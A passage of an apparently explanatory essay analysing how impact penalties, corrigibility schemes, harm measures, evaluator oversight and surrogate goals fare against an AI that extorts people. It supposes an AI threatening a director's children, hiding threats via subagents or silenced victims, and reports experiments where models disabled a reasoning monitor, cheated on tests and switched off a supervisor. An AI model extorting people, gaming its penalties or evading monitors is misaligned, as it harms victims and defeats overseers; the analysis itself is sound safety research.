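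Turner replied that the threat wouldn't be credible. AUP calculates the penalty for an action as if the AI took it and then did nothing for the rest of the epoch. In that scenario, the overseers receive the threat, the deadline passes and nothing happens. They realise that the threat was the last step in the AI's plan and that they can safely shut it down. If there is a 90% chance that they shut it down, each attainable utility falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the penalty is 0.45. Dividing this by a product of 0.1 gives a scaled penalty of 4.5, so the AI never makes the threat.

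The AI can't reduce the penalty by planning to be ruthless later, because the penalty depends on how the overseers would treat an AI that had gone idle. This is true even if the real overseers, facing an AI that can still act, are frightened enough to obey it.

The same reasoning applies to the sales director, although Turner used it only for threats against the overseers. In reality she might keep quiet for the rest of her life, but in the imagined future the AI does nothing for decades, so she would have plenty of time to lose her fear and tell someone. The chance of shutdown used in the penalty could therefore be much higher than one would estimate from reporting rates for human extortion.

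AUP compares this imagined future with a baseline in which the AI makes no threat and stays idle for the rest of the epoch. People tend to switch off machines that do nothing, as Turner noted when discussing the remaining problems. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the overseers would shut down an idle AI. A threat could then raise the chance of shutdown by at most 10 percentage points, so each attainable utility would fall by at most 0.05, from 0.05 to 0. The deterrent would be a tenth as strong as if the overseers had planned to leave the AI on.

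If the overseers really would keep their promise to leave an idle AI running unless they saw it misbehave, the threat of shutdown could make a large difference to its prospects. But they would have to give up the option of shutting the AI down because it was expensive, obsolete or made them uneasy, and the AI would have to believe that they'd keep their word for up to a century.

### Harm that needs no further action

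Turner's answer also assumes that the AI has to do something later to carry out its threat. If it has already set the harm in motion, the harm will happen even if the AI does nothing more. Whether people would then give in depends on who or what can stop the harm.

Suppose only the AI can prevent the harm to the director's children. In the imagined future it never does, so they get hurt whether or not she signs. She gains nothing by obeying and has good reason to ask for help, so the overseers would probably find out and the penalty would be high. Turner's answer therefore still works in this case.

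It doesn't work if the arrangement ends automatically when she signs, because the threat is then just as credible when the AI is idle as when it is active. If the arrangement would also cause harm whenever someone shut the AI down, the overseers would have a reason to leave it on even after they learned everything. The chance of shutdown might then not change, in which case the approval incentive would be zero.

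AUP could still penalise the AI for setting this up, because the work might use money or time and the arrangement might give the AI power it could use for other goals. But the penalty for power would be small if the arrangement could do only this one thing.

Turner wanted impact measures to be shutdown-safe, which seems to address this problem. A shutdown-safe measure should penalise plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the AI partway through, because overseers might not dare to shut down an AI carrying out such a plan. He compared such a plan to juggling bombs, which is harmless only as long as nobody interrupts the juggler. A threat that only the AI can call off is similar, because nobody could prevent the harm once the AI was shut down.

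The requirement wouldn't reliably rule out extortion. If the arrangement ends automatically when the director signs, shutting down the AI needn't make anything worse. Even when shutdown would lead to harm, the plan counts as dangerous only if the measure rates that harm as a high impact. AUP measures changes in what the AI could achieve, and injuring two children would hardly change that. Turner judged AUP to be shutdown-safe because its penalty is already calculated as if the AI stops acting, so shutting it down shouldn't cause more impact than its budget allows, but the children could be hurt without exceeding that budget.

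He recognised part of the gap when he listed, among AUP's possible flaws, that operations the AI has started don't necessarily stop when the AI does. He asked whether an impact measure should be expected to deal with this, and a measure meant to prevent extortion must.

### A helper that the penalty doesn't track

An AI could also hand its threat over to another AI. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an AUP agent could build a helper, or subagent, that largely escapes the penalty, because AUP measures only what the first AI could achieve. When the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, doing nothing carries no penalty. The first AI can therefore build its helper and then stay idle forever. It is penalized only for building the helper, which it can design to keep those penalties low.

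A shorter post, *Appendix*, illustrates this with a robot that gets a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. The designers want it to avoid squares along the corridor that would let it teleport anywhere. They give it the auxiliary goal of reaching a red button, which it can reach only by teleporting. Moving closer to a teleporter makes the red button easier to reach and moving away makes it harder, so both bring a penalty. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter. But if it has the materials to build a second robot, it can build one without a penalty and then stand still. The second robot goes straight to a teleporter and presses the blue button.

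This undermines Turner's claim that creating a powerful successor has roughly the same impact as being one. In the comments, Turner agreed that an AI could make the formal measure of its power stop matching its actual power, and called this the main open challenge for impact measures. He still thought it should be possible to define the AI's power in a way that prevents this.

Armstrong argued in the same comments that the penalty would constrain the helper only mildly, because the helper would have the same goal as the first AI and the penalty would still depend only on the first AI's abilities. Flo, who summarised the objection for the Alignment Newsletter, questioned this, arguing for example that building a helper that was going to weaken the first AI should bring a large penalty unless the weakening was reversible. Armstrong's longer post accepts that the helper is limited if the penalty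 is measured against an imagined future in which the first AI stays idle, as Turner's is. The helper can't tell that future from the real one, since the first AI is idle in both, so it can never stop protecting the first AI's attainable utilities.

Even a helper under that restriction could carry out a threat, because the restriction covers only changes to the first AI's abilities, and hurting the director's children would leave those almost unchanged.

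Armstrong also found that the first AI has to give up some control over its helper to avoid a penalty for gaining power. If it could order the helper to do anything, the helper's abilities would count as its own. Giving up this control would also make an extortion threat more credible. Schelling observed that a negotiator is more believable when nobody can change their instructions in time, and the director can't talk the AI out of something it no longer controls.

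Designers might try to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but they would need to define a helper, and Armstrong doubts that there is a clear definition. A boulder rolling towards a button can't choose to go elsewhere, and neither can a machine whose program fixes its route. He adds that an AI can exploit the problem without a helper. The penalty depends on what the AI could do in the future, so the AI can lower it by restricting its own future actions.

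But Armstrong's gridworlds contain no people who might discover the helper. If the overseers would trace the helper to the AI and shut the AI down, its attainable utilities would fall and AUP would penalise it for building the helper. His objection is stronger against the penalty on power than against the approval incentive, which fails only if the helper stays undiscovered or the overseers are too frightened of it to act.

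### An AI that accepts shutdown

Other researchers have tried to remove an AI's motive to resist shutdown, which would also remove its motive to blackmail people who want to replace it. But the risk of being shut down may then not deter the AI from making other threats.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AI systems to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, which he calls POST. During training, the AI learns to choose at random between a shorter and a longer life. If it also meets some conditions that Thornley expects any competent agent to meet, it will be neutral, meaning it never gives anything up just to change when it gets shut down.

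In his example, an AI that wants paperclips can either allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a longer life with three. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of a short life with none and a 90% chance of a longer life with two. An ordinary maximiser would resist, because it would expect 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. A neutral AI compares only lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown.

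In Thornley's example of what this can lead to, an AI that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or get $2 by stealing. It has a 1% chance of being shut down straight afterwards if it works and a 99% chance if it steals. If it survives, it earns another $100. An ordinary maximiser would work, because it would expect $100 in total from working and only $3 from stealing. The neutral AI would steal, because stealing gets it $1 more whether it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or survives ($102 rather than $101). For the same reason, it would prefer a threat that was slightly more profitable than honest work.

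He replies that people could shut the AI down without a fight and retrain it to dislike stealing. They could do the same if it made threats, but they would have to find out about the threats first, and the retraining would come too late for the first victims.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticises Thornley's approach because it can make an AI perform worse, and because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Hudson's alternative starts with any goal and produces a corrigible version of it, which gives the AI no reason to avoid changes that people request through designated channels. Shutdown counts as one of these changes. The AI gets a free option to refuse them, so it has no reason to do anything costly to prevent them. Its new reward for an action is then

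new reward = the action's value under the old goal if the AI refused changes + a small bonus for accepting them

The bonus makes accepting a change better than refusing it. Apart from that, the AI ranks its actions as it did under the old goal when it could refuse. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the AI performs as well as before until someone requests a change.

The risk of shutdown doesn't deter the transformed AI from extortion. In the contract example, the threat was worth 78 to the AI before retaliation, and honest negotiation was worth 60. Suppose the threat also brings a 30% chance that the overseers will shut the AI down, which would make it lose later work worth 100. An ordinary AI that couldn't refuse shutdown would subtract 30 from the threat's value, leaving 48, and would negotiate honestly. The transformed AI values both options as if it would refuse shutdown,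 so it subtracts nothing and makes the threat. It then accepts shutdown if the overseers shut it down.

In Hudson's own experiment, too, models that mostly stopped resisting shutdown still misbehaved. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it saw that they meant to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. When the instructions said that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time and almost stopped trying to disguise their reasoning, but they still tried to cheat 92% of the time. Hudson intended this, because the transformation is meant to leave the original goal unchanged. The models were given the transformed goal in written instructions,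 so training them to have it might produce different behaviour.

An AI's willingness to be shut down is still useful when overseers watch it closely. The monitor caught nearly every attempt to cheat before the model could submit its code. If overseers could read an AI's reasoning that reliably, they could stop a threat before the AI sent it, even though the AI didn't fear being caught. If they learned of the threat only on Thursday, they might still prevent the harm on Friday, unless the AI had already arranged it. Hudson says that corrigibility isn't a complete solution, partly because an AI can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

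Designers could also try to combine acceptance of shutdown with an impact penalty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single reward with five separate terms: deference, keeping the off-switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The low-impact term extends AUP. The weights are far enough apart that the safety terms always take priority over the task. Nayebi proves that the chance of breaking any safety property stays within a limit even if the AI has learned each term slightly wrongly.

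This would help against some threats. An AI that put truthfulness ahead of its task couldn't bluff the sales director. But it could still make a threat it meant to carry out, and a narrow threat might have very little impact as AUP measures it. Deference would protect her if the overseers had told the AI never to threaten anyone, because obeying the overseers would matter more to it than getting the contract. But they would have to think of that instruction beforehand, and the AI would have to understand which messages count as threats.

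## Do penalties that count harm to other people do better?

AUP's penalty depends on the AI's own prospects, so the children's suffering affects it only if that suffering might get the AI shut down. Other researchers have tried to measure what happens to the people an AI affects. Penalties based on such measures would give the AI a reason not to hurt the children even if nobody could find out. But they are much weaker against threats, because an AI whose threat succeeds doesn't have to hurt anyone. A more frightening threat is more likely to succeed, so the AI expects to do less harm when it makes one.

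### Caring about other agents' prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose rewarding an AI partly for leaving others able to do well. Apart from a discount for delay, its reward when it finishes a task is

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the average of V(final state)

Each V is a value function, which estimates how much reward another agent could expect from that state onwards. The average covers all the value functions the AI considers possible, weighted by probability. The two weights, α₁ and α₂, are called caring coefficients. Unlike AUP's auxiliary goals, the value functions can belong to people whose goals and abilities are nothing like the AI's.

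In one test, two agents in a simulated workshop each had to make a box, and there was only one key to the factory. Each agent lost a point for every step it took. They worked at the same time, so the first agent's extra reward was a share of what the second agent received along the way.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
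| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but spares the second agent a loss of 90. Returning it is therefore worthwhile even if the first agent gives the second agent's points a small weight, as long as that weight is above 1/90 (about 0.011). But this harm was a by-product from which the first agent gained almost nothing, whereas an extorting AI gains a contract by threatening harm.

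The weights can also differ from one agent to another. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and one of them gets very upset if anyone walks through her garden. If the first agent gives the gardener no weight, it takes the shortcut through her garden, even though it gives the third agent as much weight as itself. With a weight of 1 on the gardener, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to go the long way. An AI looking for hostages could exploit these differences by choosing someone the designers had given little or no weight, such as a digital mind.

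The basic formula also counts only what happens after the AI finishes its task. If the AI terrifies the children for a week and they have fully recovered by the time it finishes, their value functions are as high as before. The version for agents that work at the same time would count that week. Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may have a reason never to finish its task, because carrying on postpones the penalty for harming others.

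The AI needs some way to estimate how well others are doing. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent project its own rewards onto others, and describes this as a likely complement to general impact penalties. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combined the two in a gridworld where the agent could free a person trapped in a large vat only by smashing the vat. The agent could also get trapped in a vat itself, and so learn from experience that being trapped was bad.

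In a layout where the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, an agent with neither a side-effect penalty nor an empathy reward freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it smashed the vat to get past. With the penalty alone, the agent learned not to break vats, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding the empathy reward raised the rate to 99.8%. In a layout with nobody to rescue, the agent with both left the vats almost entirely alone.

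These results suggest that a measure of other people's welfare can correct an impact penalty that would otherwise protect property over people. But the method relies on the agent having been in a position similar to the other person's, and an AI that negotiates contracts has probably never experienced anything like a parent's fear for her children.

### What counts as harming someone?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if the AI had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

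harm = the average of max(0, the person's welfare after the default action − their welfare after the AI's action)

The AI then maximises the person's welfare minus λ times this harm. The "max" prevents benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same, but half of the people it kills would have lived without it. The harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. If λ is 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

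Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on outcomes, not on their causes, will lead to needless harm after some change in the environment. Harm can be avoided with little loss of benefit. In their model of antipsychotic drug doses, a dose lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

The choice of default action causes problems, though. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that an agent that takes the default action can never do harm under this definition. They use a default level of welfare instead. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that leaves them below that level, when some alternative would have led to a better outcome.

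In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers turn this into an amount:

harm = max(0, the lower of the default welfare and the welfare under the alternative − the actual welfare)

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value that any of them gives. Suppose Alice owes a waiter a 20% tip on a $100 meal but has only $5 in cash. If the waiter's welfare is the tip divided by 100, the default is 0.2 and the best she can do is 0.05. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, although the waiter still gets less than he expected.

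Measuring harm against a default level of welfare helps with lawful demands. If a customer's contract includes a late fee, the default for paying late can include paying the fee, so charging it doesn't count as harm. The do-nothing baseline would count it as harm. But someone has to choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. They note that failing to tip seems harmful in America, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects them.

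The definition from Beckers and colleagues also covers harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the AI has set up a program that will hurt the children on Friday, but hurts them itself on Thursday, so the program no longer does. The children end up no worse off than if the AI had done nothing on Thursday. The definition still counts this as harm because the AI's action actually caused the injury. Richens and colleagues offer a more complicated version of their own measure for cases like this.

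### A more frightening threat gets a smaller penalty

If a designer penalises the AI only for harm it actually does to the children, the penalty is zero when the director signs. An AI that learns by trial and error would be penalised for threats that failed but not for threats that worked, so training could teach it to make more effective threats.

Penalising expected harm seems like an obvious improvement, because the AI would have to count the chance that she refuses. The following calculation doesn't come from any of these papers. It applies their approach to the made-up numbers in the contract example, where p is the chance that the director signs, q is the chance that the AI carries out the threat if she refuses, and h is the harm to her children:

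expected harm to the children = (1 − p) × q × h

With q = 0.5 and h = 1000, making the threat frightening enough to raise p from 0.8 to 0.99 cuts the expected harm from 100 to 5, even though the threat's value to the AI rises from 78 to 98.9. Honest negotiation is worth 60, so a penalty weight of just over 0.18 would make the AI prefer it to the original threat, but the weight would have to be almost 7.8 to make the AI prefer it to the more frightening one.

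Threatening something worse can also lower the penalty. Suppose the AI threatens ten times as much harm and this reduces the chance of refusal from 20% to 1%. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50, half the earlier figure. The penalty falls whenever the chance of refusal shrinks by a larger factor than the harm grows.

The AI also harms the director by making her sign. Signing leaves her worse off than if she had never received the message, and both definitions of harm can include that loss.

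| Expected harm | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| To the children only | 100 | 5 |
| Including the director, if signing costs her 10 | 108 | 14.9 |
| Including the director, if signing costs her 300 | 340 | 302 |

If she is likely to lose her job for signing, as in the last row, the penalty stays high. But many concessions do little harm to the person who makes them. A clerk who approves a payment from a large company may lose nothing, and the company's loss may be too small to matter. An AI under this penalty would have a reason to look for targets like the clerk and to ask for small favours.

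A complete measure would also include the director's fear. This could be the largest harm a successful threat does, and it might grow as the threat became more frightening. But the AI would have to predict her fear accurately and give it enough weight. It could also reduce this part of the penalty by giving her ten minutes to decide instead of a week, so that she was afraid for less time.

*Quantifying Harm* suggests another way to keep the penalty from vanishing. People often treat small risks as larger than they are, and the measure can reflect this by replacing each probability with a weighted one. When p is 0.99, the chance that the AI hurts the children is 1 in 200. To keep the penalty at 100, the weighted probability would have to be 1 in 10. The AI could still shrink the penalty by making refusal even less likely. Beckers and colleagues also note that people sometimes ignore small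 risks, as they do when they drive, so copying human attitudes wouldn't necessarily raise the penalty.

### Charging for the threat itself

These problems arise because the penalty depends on how likely the director is to refuse. A designer could instead penalize the AI for the full harm it threatens, whether or not the director gives in. With a harm of 1000 and a weight of 0.1, the AI would lose 100 by sending the message, which is as much as the contract is worth to it. Making the threat more persuasive wouldn't reduce the penalty, and making it crueller would increase it.

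The penalty would have to depend on what the message leads the director to expect, not on what the AI plans to do. A penalty of q × h would be zero for a bluff, because the AI does not intend to carry out the threat, yet a bluff frightens the director as much as a real threat if she believes it.

A penalty for harm to other people would also be fairly small for the late-fee notice, since a small fee does little harm. But the threatened harm isn't the only thing wrong with extortion. An AI might make someone betray a friend by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret, a harm that would count as trivial under a general measure. The designer could therefore penalize the coercion itself, meaning the use of a threat to take away someone's reasonable freedom to refuse. That requires judging which demands are legitimate, because a late-fee notice and a blackmail letter can have the same form.

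In either case, the AI or an overseer has to recognise the threat. The message "Your daughter's school has no fence" contains no explicit demand or harm, but the director would understand it as a threat if it came with the contract.

### Evaluators in place of auxiliary goals

Overman and Bayati call their adaptation of AUP Calibrated Collective Oversight. It could penalise a threatening message directly, because it relies on evaluators that score each possible action. The penalty is

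Penalty(a) = the sum, over all evaluators, of |score of a − score of the baseline action|

and the AI chooses the action with the highest value of

usefulness of a − λ × Penalty(a)

If an evaluator gives the message to the director a very bad score because it threatens children, the penalty is large even if the director is certain to sign. The evaluators don't have to agree on what the AI should do, as long as their scores change when it does something objectionable. But the penalty counts changes in both directions, so an action they considered much kinder than the baseline would also get a penalty.

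The method also adjusts λ as the AI works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, the loss measures how bad the last action was, and η sets how quickly λ changes. With α and η both at 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after an action with a loss of 1 and falls by 0.01 after an action with no loss. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss will end up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI meets. They assume that the baseline action is always safe and that the penalty is never zero for any other action.

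They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games whose creators labelled the ethical violations in each choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was. Five evaluators, all running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond those. These are the average results of ten runs of one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*:

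| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, the AI committed far fewer violations and received about as much reward as it did without a penalty. The difference between 54.0 and 55.5 is well within the variation between runs. At the strictest target, it lost about a quarter of its reward and still slightly exceeded the target. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess to the runs being only 100 steps long. In this setting, a weaker model can also restrain a stronger one.

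But the method controls how often violations happen in the long run, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. Suppose, for example, that an AI rates a threat at 9 for usefulness and an honest letter at 7, and the evaluators give the threat a penalty of 33 and the letter a penalty of 5. The AI prefers the threat whenever λ is below about 0.071. In the experiments λ started at zero, so this AI would begin with a threat. If it faced the same choice repeatedly and the designer allowed violations in 10% of actions, it would settle into threatening someone once in every ten actions.

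A target of zero would be better, since λ would then never fall. But if λ starts at zero, it still rises only after the first violation. The loss in the MACHIAVELLI test also counts the violations in each action, so a threat to torture a child may count no more than a minor theft.

Secrecy would weaken the method further, because λ rises only if somebody observes the violation. If the AI frightens the director into silence, the system records a harmless action and lowers λ, making the next threat easier. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when reports arrive late, as long as the delay is limited, but a victim who never reports the threat breaks that condition.

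### Putting the limit on harm before the AI's own goal

An AI will accept any fixed penalty if the reward for doing so is large enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows this in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and an AI can either bring them water or earn a reward from its own task. The AI gets 3 points in thanks for helping. With a penalty of 10 for neglecting someone, it neglects them once its own task is worth more than 13 points, and with a penalty of 1000, the threshold rises to 1003. A fixed penalty can work if the AI's rewards have a known limit, but it must be more than twice the largest reward or loss.

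Balogh's alternative builds on neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child. The AI scores each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is to the person affected, and may choose only from actions that score at least 0.5. If no action does, it must choose the least harmful one. It uses its own reward only to choose among the actions that remain, so a more valuable contract could never make it permissible to hurt someone.

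An action's score depends on the lowest limit on harm that the AI can still guarantee if it acts well afterwards. Suppose the water is poisoned and someone needs a drink within two steps. If the AI spends the first step on its own task, nobody has been harmed yet, but it no longer has time to replace the water and help. That choice scores 0.2, while replacing the water first scores 1.

This worst-case approach avoids part of the problem with expected harm. If the AI sets up a machine that will hurt the children unless the director signs, and nobody can stop it, the worst case is that she refuses and they are hurt. The AI can't guarantee their safety, so the arrangement fails the test whether the chance of refusal is 20% or 1%.

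However, an ordinary threat would incur no more penalty than any other letter, unless the designers count the message itself as harmful. After sending it, the AI can still guarantee that the children come to no harm, because it can choose not to carry out the threat.

Balogh's second simulated world shows how they might do that. The AI has to reply to people, and one of the words it can use counts as harmful when said to someone but not when drafted in private. Balogh compared several rules from 162 starting situations across both worlds. With no restriction, the AI caused avoidable harm in 144 of them. A rule that looked only at immediate harm reduced this to 18, and the learned forward-looking rule reduced it to zero. Protecting people also reduced the AI's average reward, from 68.67 to 22.73.

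Balogh also tested an AI that could conceal what it had done. When its measure of harm relied on reports, the AI did about 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reported harm stayed at zero. When the measure was based on the recipient's actual condition, the harm stayed at the unavoidable level. A director ordered to say that all was well would produce this kind of false report.

These worlds are tiny and have a fixed list of harms, and in the second one Balogh supplied the harmful word in advance. A real AI would have to recognise threats in any wording. The rule also covers only the people and harms on the list. In a separate simulation, the AI often switched off its supervisor when its task became valuable enough, because the rule didn't protect the supervisor.

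### Does this require the knowledge that was missing?

A penalty for harm to people requires knowledge of human values, which Turner wanted impact measures to do without. If the AI judges that frightening a parent is harmless, it will make the threat and incur no penalty.

The methods above need a lot of information. To use counterfactual harm, the AI has to know what each person values, what would have happened to them otherwise, and which action counts as the default. Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain realistic value functions for other agents, and that people's rewards may be on very different scales, which may make the weights hard to choose. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to make others worse off on purpose.

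One reply is that a safeguard doesn't need a complete theory of human values. Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable to torture a child to win a contract, even though people disagree about what makes a life go well. A short list of severe harms might be much easier to get right than everything an AI would need to know to run a hospital well. Balogh argues that designers need to supply less than one might expect, and the rule in the water example uses only three grades of outcome. Overman and Bayati's evaluators are ordinary language models that can already detect many kinds of mistreatment. If people write the list and test the evaluators separately from the AI's main training, the safeguard and the training needn't share the same mistakes.

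Safeguards also need some information about harm. Balogh proves that if an AI's objective and information don't depend on what happens to the recipient, it will learn the same behaviour even if someone swaps the labels for harmful and harmless outcomes. Indirect protection, such as AUP's penalty for a higher risk of shutdown, is still possible, but it works only because the overseers care about harm.

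The reply is convincing for accidents. An AI that does damage as a by-product isn't looking for gaps in the list, so even a rough list would catch many of the worst cases. But an extorting AI can choose its threat, and it needs only one that the target fears greatly and the measure barely penalizes. If the list covers only injuries to people, for example, the AI can threaten someone's reputation, an animal or a simulated mind.

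## Can threats against people or their AI systems be made useless?

Penalties and training restrain an AI only if its designers use them. The people it might threaten can't count on that, but they can change what a threat achieves. They can refuse to give in, which removes the AI's reason for making the threat, or they can arrange for nobody to be hurt when a threat fails.

### Refusing to give in

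In the contract example, the threat was worth 78 to the AI. If the AI knows that the sales director will never sign, the threat is worth −10, because the AI loses 10 on average by carrying it out. Honest negotiation is worth 60, so the threat becomes the worse option once her chance of signing falls below about 64%. But if the AI has no honest route, even a small chance that she will sign makes the threat worthwhile.

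A policy of refusal deters the AI only if the AI knows about it and believes it. The director can announce that she would never sign under threat, but the AI may expect a mother to change her mind. Her employer could make the policy more believable by requiring a second signature from someone the AI can't identify. Then she couldn't give the AI what it wanted, however frightened she was.

If the AI makes the threat anyway, refusing is worse for her children. The expected harm to them is 100 if she has an 80% chance of signing and 500 if she always refuses. Always refusing therefore reduces the harm to children like hers only if it prevents more than four out of five threats.

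### The evidence from kidnappings

Governments have argued for decades about whether refusing concessions prevents many threats. Since 1973, the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

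Jenkins (2018) is more doubtful in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND. He reports that RAND's studies in the 1970s found little connection between a government's policy and whether kidnappings continued. One database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, although people generally believe that France and Germany pay ransoms and that the United States and Britain don't. These totals don't account for how many people from each country were in dangerous places, so they don't settle whether refusing ransoms deters kidnapping. The estimates from Brandt and colleagues may have a similar problem, because Jenkins notes that many later kidnappings took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or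 Britons.

Individual cases support part of each view. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the kidnapped American ambassador. Guerrillas kidnapped the German ambassador and then the Swiss ambassador in 1970, and Brazil released 40 prisoners for the first and 70 for the second. Giving in appears to have encouraged more kidnappings. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate. In Argentina, the government took a hard line, and the guerrillas turned to kidnapping company executives, for ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it, though he admits he is on "soft ground".

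He says a policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers, because they may not know about it, believe it, or care. They had reason to doubt it in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released. And terrorists often don't care, because a kidnapping brings publicity whether or not anyone pays.

An AI that wants only a signature gains nothing from publicity, so it is more like a criminal who wants only cash than like a terrorist. It could probably also find out more about its target's policy than a kidnapping gang could. Refusal might therefore deter such an AI better than it deters terrorists. The Argentine case is more worrying, because an AI that expects one supplier to refuse can threaten another.

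The hostage evidence also suggests that refusing concessions can prevent many kidnappings and yet lead to more deaths among hostages. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from West Point, the American military academy, which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages but only 12% of their other Western hostages. A crude calculation combines these rates with the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. If a country that refuses concessions has 100 kidnappings and 47 deaths, a country that makes them would have 187 kidnappings but only about 22 deaths. This probably overstates how many more hostages die because of refusal, since jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans. It also leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransoms.

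Catching kidnappers seems to work better than either policy. Kidnapping for ransom is uncommon in the United States, even though families there routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. The nearest equivalent for an AI is shutdown, which deters an AI only if its goals give it a reason to avoid being shut down.

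Companies could also delegate their negotiations to AI agents that never give in to threats. Such an agent has no children who could be threatened, and a threatener might be able to inspect its instructions and see that threats are pointless. But Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threateners might punish targets who adopt such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. They would do so by harming whatever those targets care about most.

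### Making a failed threat harmless

Baumann instead proposes leaving an AI agent susceptible to threats but changing what the threatener would do if the agent refused. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld, then a researcher at the centre. Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the following year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business. A rival, Alice, could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Before any threat arrives, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent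 gives in, she gets the market as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the advertisements would have cost Bob $500. When his agent refuses and Alice follows through, the surrogate goal saves him that $500 and costs Alice nothing extra. In every other case, they both end up where they would have been without it. A change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer call this one a safe Pareto improvement because it holds however the agents would have bargained. Bob doesn't need to know how likely his agent is to give in, and he and Alice don't need to agree on what would be fair.

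The improvement depends on three conditions:

- Carrying out the new threat has to cost Alice as much as carrying out the old one. If burning money is much cheaper for her, she will make more threats, and if it costs her more, she will go back to the advertisements.
- The agent has to be as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one. If it reasons that burned money hurts nobody and always refuses, Alice has no reason to switch.
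- Alice has to believe that the agent really responds this way.

Each condition is hard to meet. Whether carrying out the two threats would be equally bad for the threatener depends on circumstances that Bob may not know about. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who knows better than the target how much a threat would damage the threatener's reputation or provoke other people. Burning money is also usually less risky than hurting someone, so even if both threats required the same spending, the surrogate threat might in practice be less bad for the threatener to carry out.

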